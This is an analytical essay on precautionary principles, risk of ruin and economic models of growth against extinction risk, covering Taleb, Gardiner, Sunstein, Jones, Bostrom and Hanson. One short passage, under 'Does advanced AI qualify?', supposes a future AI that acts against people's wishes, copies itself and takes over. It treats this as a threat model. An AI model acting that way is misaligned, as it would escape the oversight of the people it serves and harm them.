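Physicists have sometimes had something close to such a test. In 1942, while working on the atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that it would not, and the first nuclear explosion confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom contrasts this with the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, for which scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom also asks what the leaders of the bomb project would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of destroying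 all life and ten more years of study could have settled the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. When a rival will not wait, a test costs far more than 2, and it may not prevent the disaster.

Now suppose that no test exists and the developers can learn only by deploying. Waiting then brings no information, so they should deploy now if *q* is below about 9 percent and otherwise never deploy. Deutsch's warning against delay is most persuasive in this case, but if the loss of 100 stands for the end of civilization, nobody would be left to learn from it.

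A contained trial may avoid this problem by limiting the damage. Doctors, for example, give a new drug to a few hundred volunteers before they offer it to millions of patients. Suppose a trial also lowers the payoff by 2, and a dangerous technology does damage of 1 during the trial instead of 100. With a 5 percent chance of danger, the trial is worth about 7.5, nearly the same as a perfect test. If dangerous technologies escaped from half of their trials and caused the full loss, the trial's value would fall to about 5, slightly more than the 4.5 from deploying at once. If they escaped from nine in ten, it would be worth 3, less than deploying at once. A trial that always contains the technology but misses the danger half the time is also worth about 5.

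Much therefore depends on whether people can make a trial small enough to survive and realistic enough to reveal the danger. Engineers can do this with a new boiler, since it can explode in a test shed without harming the next town. An engineered virus is harder to contain because it can spread from a single infected technician. Some dangers appear only on a large scale, as with CFCs, which did no noticeable harm in one refrigerator. Developers who want to learn by trial and error need to show beforehand why other people would still be able to learn from the trial's worst result.

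## Precaution limited to ruin: Taleb, Gardiner and their critics, 2006 to 2021

Wildavsky and several other critics of precaution conceded that people can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it. Two attempts to save the precautionary principle build on that concession by confining the principle to the worst losses. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it to cases that meet four conditions. In 2014 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four colleagues limited it to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Both versions leave most invention alone and so avoid much of the earlier charge of incoherence. They have difficulty with cases where avoiding one kind of ruin exposes people to another.

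### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his example, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, someone with no idea how likely the bullet is should choose the second option.

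Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the option worth 7 or 6, because 6 is better than 5. But if the higher figure has a 99 percent chance in each case, that option is worth 6.99 on average and the other is worth 14.9. Gardiner therefore took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last one below:

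1. Decision makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so fanciful threats do not count.

Gardiner thought that buying insurance fitted these conditions, and that a reasonable case could be made for climate change and genetically modified crops too.

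The condition about gains is the most problematic. If people give up almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, they hardly need a principle to justify avoiding it. In real disputes they usually give up a lot. Sunstein's example is that very rapid cuts in greenhouse gases could lead to higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. Jonathan Aldred proposed a stricter reading, on which some losses are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reading makes the principle less trivial but, like the escape from Peterson's theorem, rules out every trade-off with ordinary benefits. Dynamists would also deny that they care little about unforeseen discoveries.

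### Why small risks add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, based their version of the principle on the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't bet again. A gambler who keeps making bets that carry a small chance of losing everything will eventually do so.

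Suppose an activity has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization each time people do it. The chance of civilization surviving 1,000 repetitions is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of it surviving 5,000 is less than 1 percent. Making the activity ten times safer only postpones the problem, because the chance of surviving 10,000 repetitions would then be about 37 percent.

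Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Imagine 1,000 gamblers who start with $100 each. In every round, each has a 99.9 percent chance of gaining 1 percent and a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything. After 1,000 rounds, about 370 have $2.1 million each and the rest have nothing, so the average is roughly $770,000. After 10,000 rounds, the expected average is far higher, but there is about a 96 percent chance that all 1,000 are broke. The expected average keeps rising because it includes a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Civilization is like a single gambler, with no other players to share its losses.

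Taleb and colleagues concluded that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They also argued that because ruin is permanent, it does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Both conclusions go too far. Ruin becomes inevitable only if people keep running the risk and it does not shrink fast enough, and in Ord's arithmetic it does. Taleb and colleagues answer that whoever accepts one "one-off" risk has the same reason to accept the next, but a fixed risk budget like Ord's would stop people from accepting such risks indefinitely. If ruin does infinite harm and every option carries some chance of extinction, including doing nothing, then every option is infinitely bad and nobody can compare them. It makes more sense to compare the chances of ruin.

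### Which dangers count

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and has a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme events are common enough to dominate the total. Wealth is fat-tailed, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion together, whereas no adult weighs as much as ten average ones because human weight is thin-tailed.

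When a distribution has thin tails, events quickly become negligibly rare as their size increases. On a bell curve, a four-standard-deviation event is about 700 times rarer than a two-standard-deviation event. On a simple fat-tailed curve, an event twice as large may be only half as common, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that nothing terrible will happen. Taleb and colleagues think connections between places or institutions fatten the tails. Banks became more dependent on one another in the late twentieth century, and people underestimated the danger before the crash of 2008 because the figures had been stable for two decades.

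Taleb and colleagues argue that when harm is both systemic and fat-tailed, the people proposing an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They consider ordinary risk management enough for everything else. They exempt vaccines, and they exempt small amounts of nuclear power because the damage from a reactor accident is local. They agree with Wildavsky that progress comes from tinkering in which mistakes stay small, and they want barriers that stop harm from spreading. Where possible, they advise removing a dangerous activity rather than adding a new intervention, which may create new dangers.

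### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argued that genetically modified (GM) crops clearly fell under the precautionary principle. They can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers grow them over huge areas, and in 2014 GM varieties made up almost 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of soybeans. In traditional breeding, harmful varieties tend to die out locally before they spread, whereas a company can distribute a new GM variety everywhere within a few years. Taleb and colleagues compared arguing that GM crops would prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

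Their critics in biology replied that no crop could spread in the way the argument requires. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, pointed out that no plant species grows everywhere. Breeders have to adapt each variety to local temperatures, soils and day lengths, which takes many genes. Most strains of plant disease are also regional, so one strain would be very unlikely to destroy the world's food supply. If a plant that grew everywhere were possible, conventional breeders could presumably produce it too.

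The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue objected to treating GM crops as a single class. In *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), he compared two potatoes that lack the same kind of starch. Scientists made one by transferring genes and the other by inducing random mutations, and he saw no reason to fear only the first. Conventional breeders had produced a highly toxic potato, the Lenape. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues explained on their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, that they meant only transgenic crops, those with transferred genes. This narrows the class but does not explain why only the transgenic potato could cause a global disaster.

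Taleb and colleagues dismissed demands for biological expertise as the "carpenter fallacy", arguing that nobody asks a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette. But their test depends on whether harm can spread across the whole system, which for crops is a biological question. To show the danger of growing one crop everywhere, they cited the potato famine of the 1840s, which involved ordinary potatoes. The famine was horrific, killing about a million people in Ireland, but the harm was regional.

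The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a large American review, later found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale posed different health risks from other crops, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. The reviewers acknowledged that subtle, long-term effects are hard to detect. Taleb would call this absence of evidence, and a few decades of safe harvests indeed cannot rule out a very rare disaster, but they cannot rule one out for conventional crops either.

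This suggests that people who use the principle should explain how the harm would spread before they demand proof of safety, but it doesn't refute the principle. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and colleagues called genetic modification a "subplot".

### Sunstein's partial acceptance

Sunstein, who had called the strongest versions of the precautionary principle incoherent, accepted a limited use of maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still called it generally "a terrible idea" for regulators. But in *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein (2021) argued that officials may need it when they lack important information and the worst outcome is disastrous. In a 2024 article, he added that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are fairly similar, and caution does not itself cause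 extremely large losses.

He gives two reasons for keeping the exception narrow. First, a society may face 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends everything on preventing one, it has nothing left for the other 999, or for lesser disasters that are 90 percent likely. Second, new technologies may bring "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is also unknown, and a regulator who looks only at worst cases will ignore them.

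Sunstein found some support for a compromise in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose rules for distributing income. Most rejected maximin and preferred the highest average income, provided that nobody fell below a set minimum. A similar rule for technology would limit the chance of ruin and let people pursue any gains within that limit. Whoever set the limit would still have to estimate that chance, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

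### Ruin on both sides

Limiting precaution to risks of ruin does not help if every option could lead to ruin. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), published in Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester answered Taleb and colleagues with Deutsch's argument that standing still is dangerous. He cited the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 percent of Europeans and had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

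Taleb and colleagues consider natural ruin extremely unlikely, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Only survivors can study this record, as with Deutsch's evidence from history. It also covers life in general, so it is weak evidence of how long a civilization with nuclear weapons will last. Taleb and colleagues' advice to remove dangerous activities does not help against an asteroid, which people can deflect only by building something new.

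Maximin gives no answer when the worst outcome of every option is extinction, and it can rule out a cure. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The treatment would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17, because the lake might die anyway. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin rules out the treatment, however likely it is to work.

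A better approach is to add up the chances of ruin from every source. Suppose civilization has a background risk of extinction of 0.1 percent a year. A new technology would cut this to 0.05 percent, but introducing it carries a one-off 5 percent risk of extinction. The chances of surviving for *T* years are:

- without the technology, 0.999 to the power of *T*
- with the technology, 0.95 × 0.9995 to the power of *T*

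The two are equal when *T* = ln(1/0.95) ÷ ln(0.9995/0.999), or about 102 years.

| Years | Chance of survival without the technology | Chance of survival with the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1 percent | 92.7 percent |
| 100 | 90.5 percent | 90.4 percent |
| 200 | 81.9 percent | 86.0 percent |
| 500 | 60.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| 1,000 | 36.8 percent | 57.6 percent |

People who care only about the next century should therefore reject the technology, but those who care about the distant future should accept it, because it raises civilization's expected lifetime from about 1,000 years to 1,900. This gives the dynamists a good answer to Taleb and colleagues, who want humanity to last as long as possible but whose principle would forbid the option that makes this more likely.

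The answer works against giving up the technology forever, but much less well against delaying it. In this example, each year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by about 0.05 percentage points, so a delay in which nobody learned anything would only add to the danger. Ten years of waiting lower it by about half a point, which is worthwhile if safety research brings the one-off risk below about 4.5 percent. Waiting would be worthwhile for up to 52 years if research could halve the risk, and for up to 102 years if it could eliminate the risk.

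The result also depends on how much protection the technology gives. Suppose it improved survival only by preventing asteroid impacts that happen once in 500,000 years. Even if every such impact meant extinction, the technology would take more than 25,000 years to offset a one-off 5 percent risk. A technology that raised the background risk would never offset it. The example keeps the yearly risks fixed, whereas economists who model growth let them change as people get richer.

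### Does advanced AI qualify?

Taleb and colleagues did not discuss AI in their paper. Most present uses of AI would not meet their test for ruin, since a program that misreads X-rays in one hospital does only local harm. If every hospital used the same program, its mistakes would spread as a disease spreads through a single crop. Hospitals could still recover from that, and they could reduce the risk by using several competing programs, which Postrel's followers would also like.

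The case is stronger for a future system that could act against people's wishes and copy itself. Software needs no particular soil or climate, so the main biological objection to the argument about crops does not apply. The most capable models, however, need many specialized chips, which limits where they can run. A takeover by such a system would also be hard to reverse. Sceptics reply that people would have several chances to stop it first, or that such systems are too speculative to count as a realistic threat.

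AI gives a mixed result on Gardiner's conditions. Sunstein sees no sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent, so AI appears to meet the condition about unknown probabilities. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. But Sunstein also thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, so at least a permanent ban fails the condition about gains. A short delay would give up much less and might meet it. Sunstein still ends by defending strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

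### Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare arguments about extinction to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who exploits research on existential risk. If the future holds 100 trillion lives, even a one in a trillion chance of saving them is worth 100 lives in expectation, so a mugger who claimed to offer that chance could persuade many people to hand over their wallets.

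Taleb's argument is especially vulnerable to this charge, because if a harm is infinite, any chance of it above zero outweighs everything else. Taleb and colleagues reply that they would not act on a threat like the Loch Ness monster, because it could hurt only people near the lake. This reply rules out small harms but not large ones that are absurdly unlikely. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic does rule those out, but people can still disagree about what is realistic.

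In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) suggest a "many muggers" reply. It resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, his argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. For every god who rewards belief, people can imagine another who punishes it. Likewise, for every far-fetched way a technology might kill everyone, people can imagine an equally far-fetched way that banning it might. Such possibilities therefore give no reason to prefer banning the technology or allowing it.

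Most warnings about AI do not depend on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a Thing of Things post, reports typical answers of 10, 20 or 50 percent when its writer asked people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade. These estimates may be badly wrong, and people who choose such work are probably more worried than most. But critics then have to show that the estimates are too high, rather than object to the use of small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a forum post, adds that societies routinely guard against risks of one in a million.

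*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a post from April 2026, makes a subtler version of the charge. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A decision should depend on how much it would change the risk. If the danger is 10 percent but one researcher's career would reduce it by only one in a billion, the researcher is still acting on a tiny chance. In expectation, though, that career would save 8 of the 8 billion people now alive, which compares well with most careers.

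As a commenter on the post noted, the dispute is often about what the world should do. A policy that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent would save 80 million people in expectation, and nobody would call that a Pascal's mugging. Critics who doubt such a policy exists, or suspect it would raise the risk, would do better to argue that directly.

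## Growth against extinction risk: the economic models, 2003 to 2026

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of whether faster technological progress makes extinction more or less likely, and how much risk its benefits would justify. Critics of risk-minimization cite several of these models as evidence that slowing down is dangerous or gives up too much. The recommended delays range from none to millions of years, mainly because the modellers disagree about whose lives count and how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

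### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that utilitarians should maximize safety rather than speed. Each year of delay in settling the reachable universe does waste potential lives, because an advanced civilization could support enormous numbers of happy people there. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small share of the future. If space stayed habitable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than that.

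This comparison assumes that the delay is temporary and that people not yet born count as much as anyone else. Someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry, since those people must live long enough to benefit. Bostrom returned to this case in 2026.

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Tyler Cowen argued that a society should maximize its sustainable rate of growth, within the limits of nearly absolute human rights. He measured growth in "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household work and the environment to ordinary income. His main reason was that small differences in growth rates compound. If the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been less than a third as rich as they were, or about as rich as Mexicans. Cowen also refused to value people's well-being less merely because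 they live later.

These premises lead close to risk-minimization, since a catastrophe would end growth for good. Cowen partly accepts this. He insists that growth be sustainable, and he treats the stability of civilization as being as important as growth. But he doubts that humanity has a very long future, and has guessed elsewhere that civilization may last only several hundred more years. If it has 700 years left, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of seven years instead of ten million. Cowen's followers and Bostrom's can therefore agree about ethics but disagree about policy because they differ on how long they expect civilization to last.

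### Why risk might rise and then fall

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2020 working paper that growth itself could make civilization safer. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to build weapons that would destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He found that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. The argument extends Wildavsky's "richer is safer" from ordinary accidents to extinction. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, recommended it to a wide audience.

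The fuller version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), begins with a world where the yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology. If one level carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a civilization is safer spending ten years there than twenty. Moving faster through every level therefore lowers the total risk, unless catastrophe was certain anyway. Freezing technology at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain, because the same risk recurs every year without end.

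To explain why the risk might ever fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The yearly risk is

*d* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and *d*, α and β are constants. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves and the risk falls by half.

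A poor society spends everything on consumption because extra consumption is worth a lot to it. As people grow richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

The models' results depend heavily on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total benefit can never exceed a fixed limit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1. Otherwise the planner never shifts enough resources from consumption to safety.

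Their simulation uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and treats 1949 as its first year. The yearly risk is now about 0.1 percent and starts to fall around the middle of this century, and civilization has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. With the same figures, halving the yearly risk for twenty years without changing growth would raise it by about 0.8 points. So even where growth makes people safer, a good targeted measure can improve the chance of survival as much as a ten-year advance in technology.

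The safe society at the end of the simulation would also disappoint most accelerationists. Technology keeps growing at 2 percent a year, but consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 percent, and people give up an ever larger share of what they could consume. They become safe by spending enormous amounts on safety or by banning profitable but risky activities.

### Where acceleration raises the risk

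The planner in this model weighs costs and benefits for everyone, which no real government does. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one critic pointed out that even rich governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse their result.

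The danger may also come from inventing new technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with existing ones. If each experiment carries the same risk at any speed, faster progress brings the danger sooner but doesn't change the total risk. If each experiment becomes riskier when many are run at once, perhaps because people have no time to study the results, faster progress raises the total.

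For example, suppose a society must run 100 risky experiments before it becomes safe. It faces a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and running *r* experiments a year adds *r*² × 0.1 percent. The experiments take 100/*r* years, so the yearly risks add up to 10 × (1/*r* + *r*) percent. The total is 20 percent at one experiment a year, 25 percent at either two a year or one every two years, and about 43 percent at four a year.

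The later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), similarly found that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, uses the paper to argue against slowing down. But it also quotes their statement that this rate can be finite, which means that a society can grow too fast. Nobody has measured how the danger of an experiment changes with the pace of research, so nobody can tell from the mathematics whether the world is now above or below that rate.

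### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster progress raises the risk of extinction, its benefits might justify that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

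Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones started with *v* at 6, so people would give up six years' worth of consumption for one more year of life. The planner's choice then works as follows:

1. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, a gain of 0.1.
2. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth *v*, an expected loss of 0.01*v*.
3. The planner should therefore switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10.
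4. Under logarithmic utility *v* rises by 0.1 a year, so it takes 40 years to get from 6 to 10.

By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and the chance that the AI has killed everyone is 33 percent. If risk aversion is 2, *v* reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher, and the planner accepts a total risk of about 4 percent. If risk aversion is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at a risk of about 2 percent. These planners agree on all the facts about the AI and differ only in how much they value extra consumption once they are rich. If the AI's yearly risk were 2 percent, they would stop at a *v* of 5, so none of them would switch it on.

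Cures for disease raise the extinction risk people would accept, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. Suppose people face a 1 percent chance of death each year and discount the future at 1 percent a year. Their future is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present life. If AI halved their chance of death, it would be worth 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67. They would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 percent in exchange, even if they became no richer. Jones likewise found that the prospect of longer lives greatly raises the tolerable risk. The model therefore supports a stronger case for acceleration based on medical advances than one based on wealth.

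In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones pointed out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He found that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce AI risk was worthwhile in most of the cases he considered, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

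### Growiec and Prettner's stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first posted in 2025) replaced the yearly risk of extinction with a single gamble. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI. With it, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows at 30 percent a year forever. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year.

Under logarithmic utility, the value of a future with steady growth *g* and discount rate ρ is (ln *C* + *g*/ρ)/ρ, where *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the lowest level at which people can survive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that *C* is about 47,000, which makes ln *C* about 10.76. Leaving out the final division by ρ, which affects both options equally, gives:

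- without AI, 10.76 + 0.0175/0.03 = 11.34
- with AI that turns out well, 10.76 + 0.30/0.03 = 20.76

The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than 11.34/20.76, or about 55 percent, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45 percent. At a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent, and at 2 to about 0.001 percent. They conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would almost always refuse to develop such an AI unless it was nearly certain to be safe.

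The tiny limits depend on the figure of 47,000. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people who consume 47,000 times what they need to survive already enjoy 99.5 percent of the maximum benefit consumption could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. The same figure makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model and about 4 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The table shows the same calculation with Jones's value of 6 and everything else unchanged.

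| Risk aversion | Highest risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner | Highest risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

Higher risk aversion lowers the limit in both columns, but a limit of 8 or 16 percent would still permit a level of risk that many people who work on AI consider roughly realistic. The paper is therefore good evidence that risk aversion matters, but weak evidence that almost no risk is acceptable.

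The choice also depends on the discount rate. A planner with logarithmic utility would take the AI boom even if it were certain to end in extinction after 42 years, because events that far away count for less than a third as much as events today. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept only if extinction were at least 196 years away. Cowen and the longtermists, who refuse to discount future people's well-being, would reject the boom in both cases.

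Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. Even a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years, so this is less absurd than it sounds. Under the same assumptions, the planner would postpone the whole boom by up to about eight years to eliminate the 10 percent risk, or up to about six years with Jones's value of life. Logarithmic utility favours growth more than most economists think realistic, so these results strongly support a delay of several years if it would actually make AI safe.

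### The best timing for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counted only the years that people now alive can expect to live, not the lives of future generations. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

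The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. If people can also wait for safer systems, launching now is harder to justify. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. At the same rate of progress, the best delay is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and launching at once is best if it starts at 5 percent.

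The delay is eight months because the gains and losses from waiting nearly cancel. In the first year, waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. But Bostrom represented a life expectancy of 40 years by a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so deaths during the wait cancel the gain. This rate is much too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die in old age, several decades from now. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting almost nine years.

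Someone who cares about the survival of civilization should wait longer still. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Binder wrote in 2021, weighs the dangers of launching too early against the other catastrophes that might happen in the meantime. The best time to launch comes when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, in proportion, than a year's background risk would take away. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the results are:

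| What the decision-maker cares about | Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5 percent | 8 months |
| People now alive, with a lower death rate | 1 percent | almost 9 years |
| Survival of civilization, with a small background risk | 0.1 percent | 29 years |

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that stage quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, let chips accumulate and enable a sudden advance later, or become a permanent ban.

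*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read Bostrom as mostly favouring rushing, which Häggström found abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration, although Bostrom had assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". Others pointed out that counting only people's own remaining years leaves out their wish for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

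Bostrom replied that he had examined one part of ethics on its own and would not endorse it as the whole. He also denied that the 97 percent figure describes an acceptable risk. His defence of the method is fair, since voters and governments do care mostly about living people. But a paper that covers only one part of ethics cannot show when to launch superintelligence all things considered. Its case for very short delays is also considerably weaker if one assumes a realistic death rate.

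### Slowing everything or only the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth covers only an acceleration in which every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. They give an example of what can happen otherwise. A dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while safety measures improve at their own pace and divide the danger by (1 + *t*)². The yearly risk is therefore (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). Three values of *k* show how the speed of the dangerous technology matters:

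- If *k* is 0.5, the risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is *e*^−2, or about 14 percent.
- If *k* is 1.5, the sum grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain.
- If *k* is 0, the dangerous technology stays at its present level. The sum is 1, and the chance of survival is about 37 percent.

Some people think AI resembles this example. The 2019 forum discussion cites arguments by Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and benefits less from extra computing power, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* instead proposed spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this lowers the risk directly, without a society having to become richer first.

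The case against general stasis holds up well when the assumptions change. If any existing technology carries a yearly risk that only further progress can remove, a permanent freeze makes catastrophe certain, whatever people's risk aversion or discount rate. The case against slowing one dangerous technology is much weaker, because it depends on whether safety keeps improving in the meantime. In the example, freezing the dangerous technology raises the chance of survival from 14 to 37 percent only because safety measures keep improving. If safety researchers needed more advanced versions of that technology for their work, so freezing it stopped their progress too, the yearly risk would never fall and the chance of survival would be zero.

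## Economists against global regulation of the future

Economists use growth models to study how fast a planner should let technology advance, but the world has no such planner. It has about 200 governments, and several economists and lawyers regard this division as a safeguard, because countries can learn from one another's mistakes and people can leave a country that goes wrong. They fear that a worldwide effort to control dangerous technology would remove this safeguard. Robin Hanson has developed the argument furthest, mostly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

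### Countries that copy each other

Hanson noticed that one country's ban on a useful technology often fails to make other countries keener to try it, as competition between them should. *The World Forager Elite*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites similar rules around the world on nuclear power, aviation and human cloning. By Hanson's account, the United States had a reasonable system of property rights in radio frequencies until Herbert Hoover replaced it with government control, and nearly every other country copied the worse system for decades. In 2020, health authorities planned to treat the coronavirus like earlier viruses, then suddenly adopted lockdowns and masks almost everywhere.

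Hanson's explanation is that prestigious people in every country talk to one another and reach a consensus. Regulators follow it because the public blames them far more for a failure if they were doing something unusual. Hanson compares this to bands of foragers, who settled problems by gossip and looked down on anyone who ignored the result. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he called this elite culture a "close substitute" for a world government. *Staying Like Foragers* blames overconfident intellectuals for regulating away the pressures that weed out bad practices.

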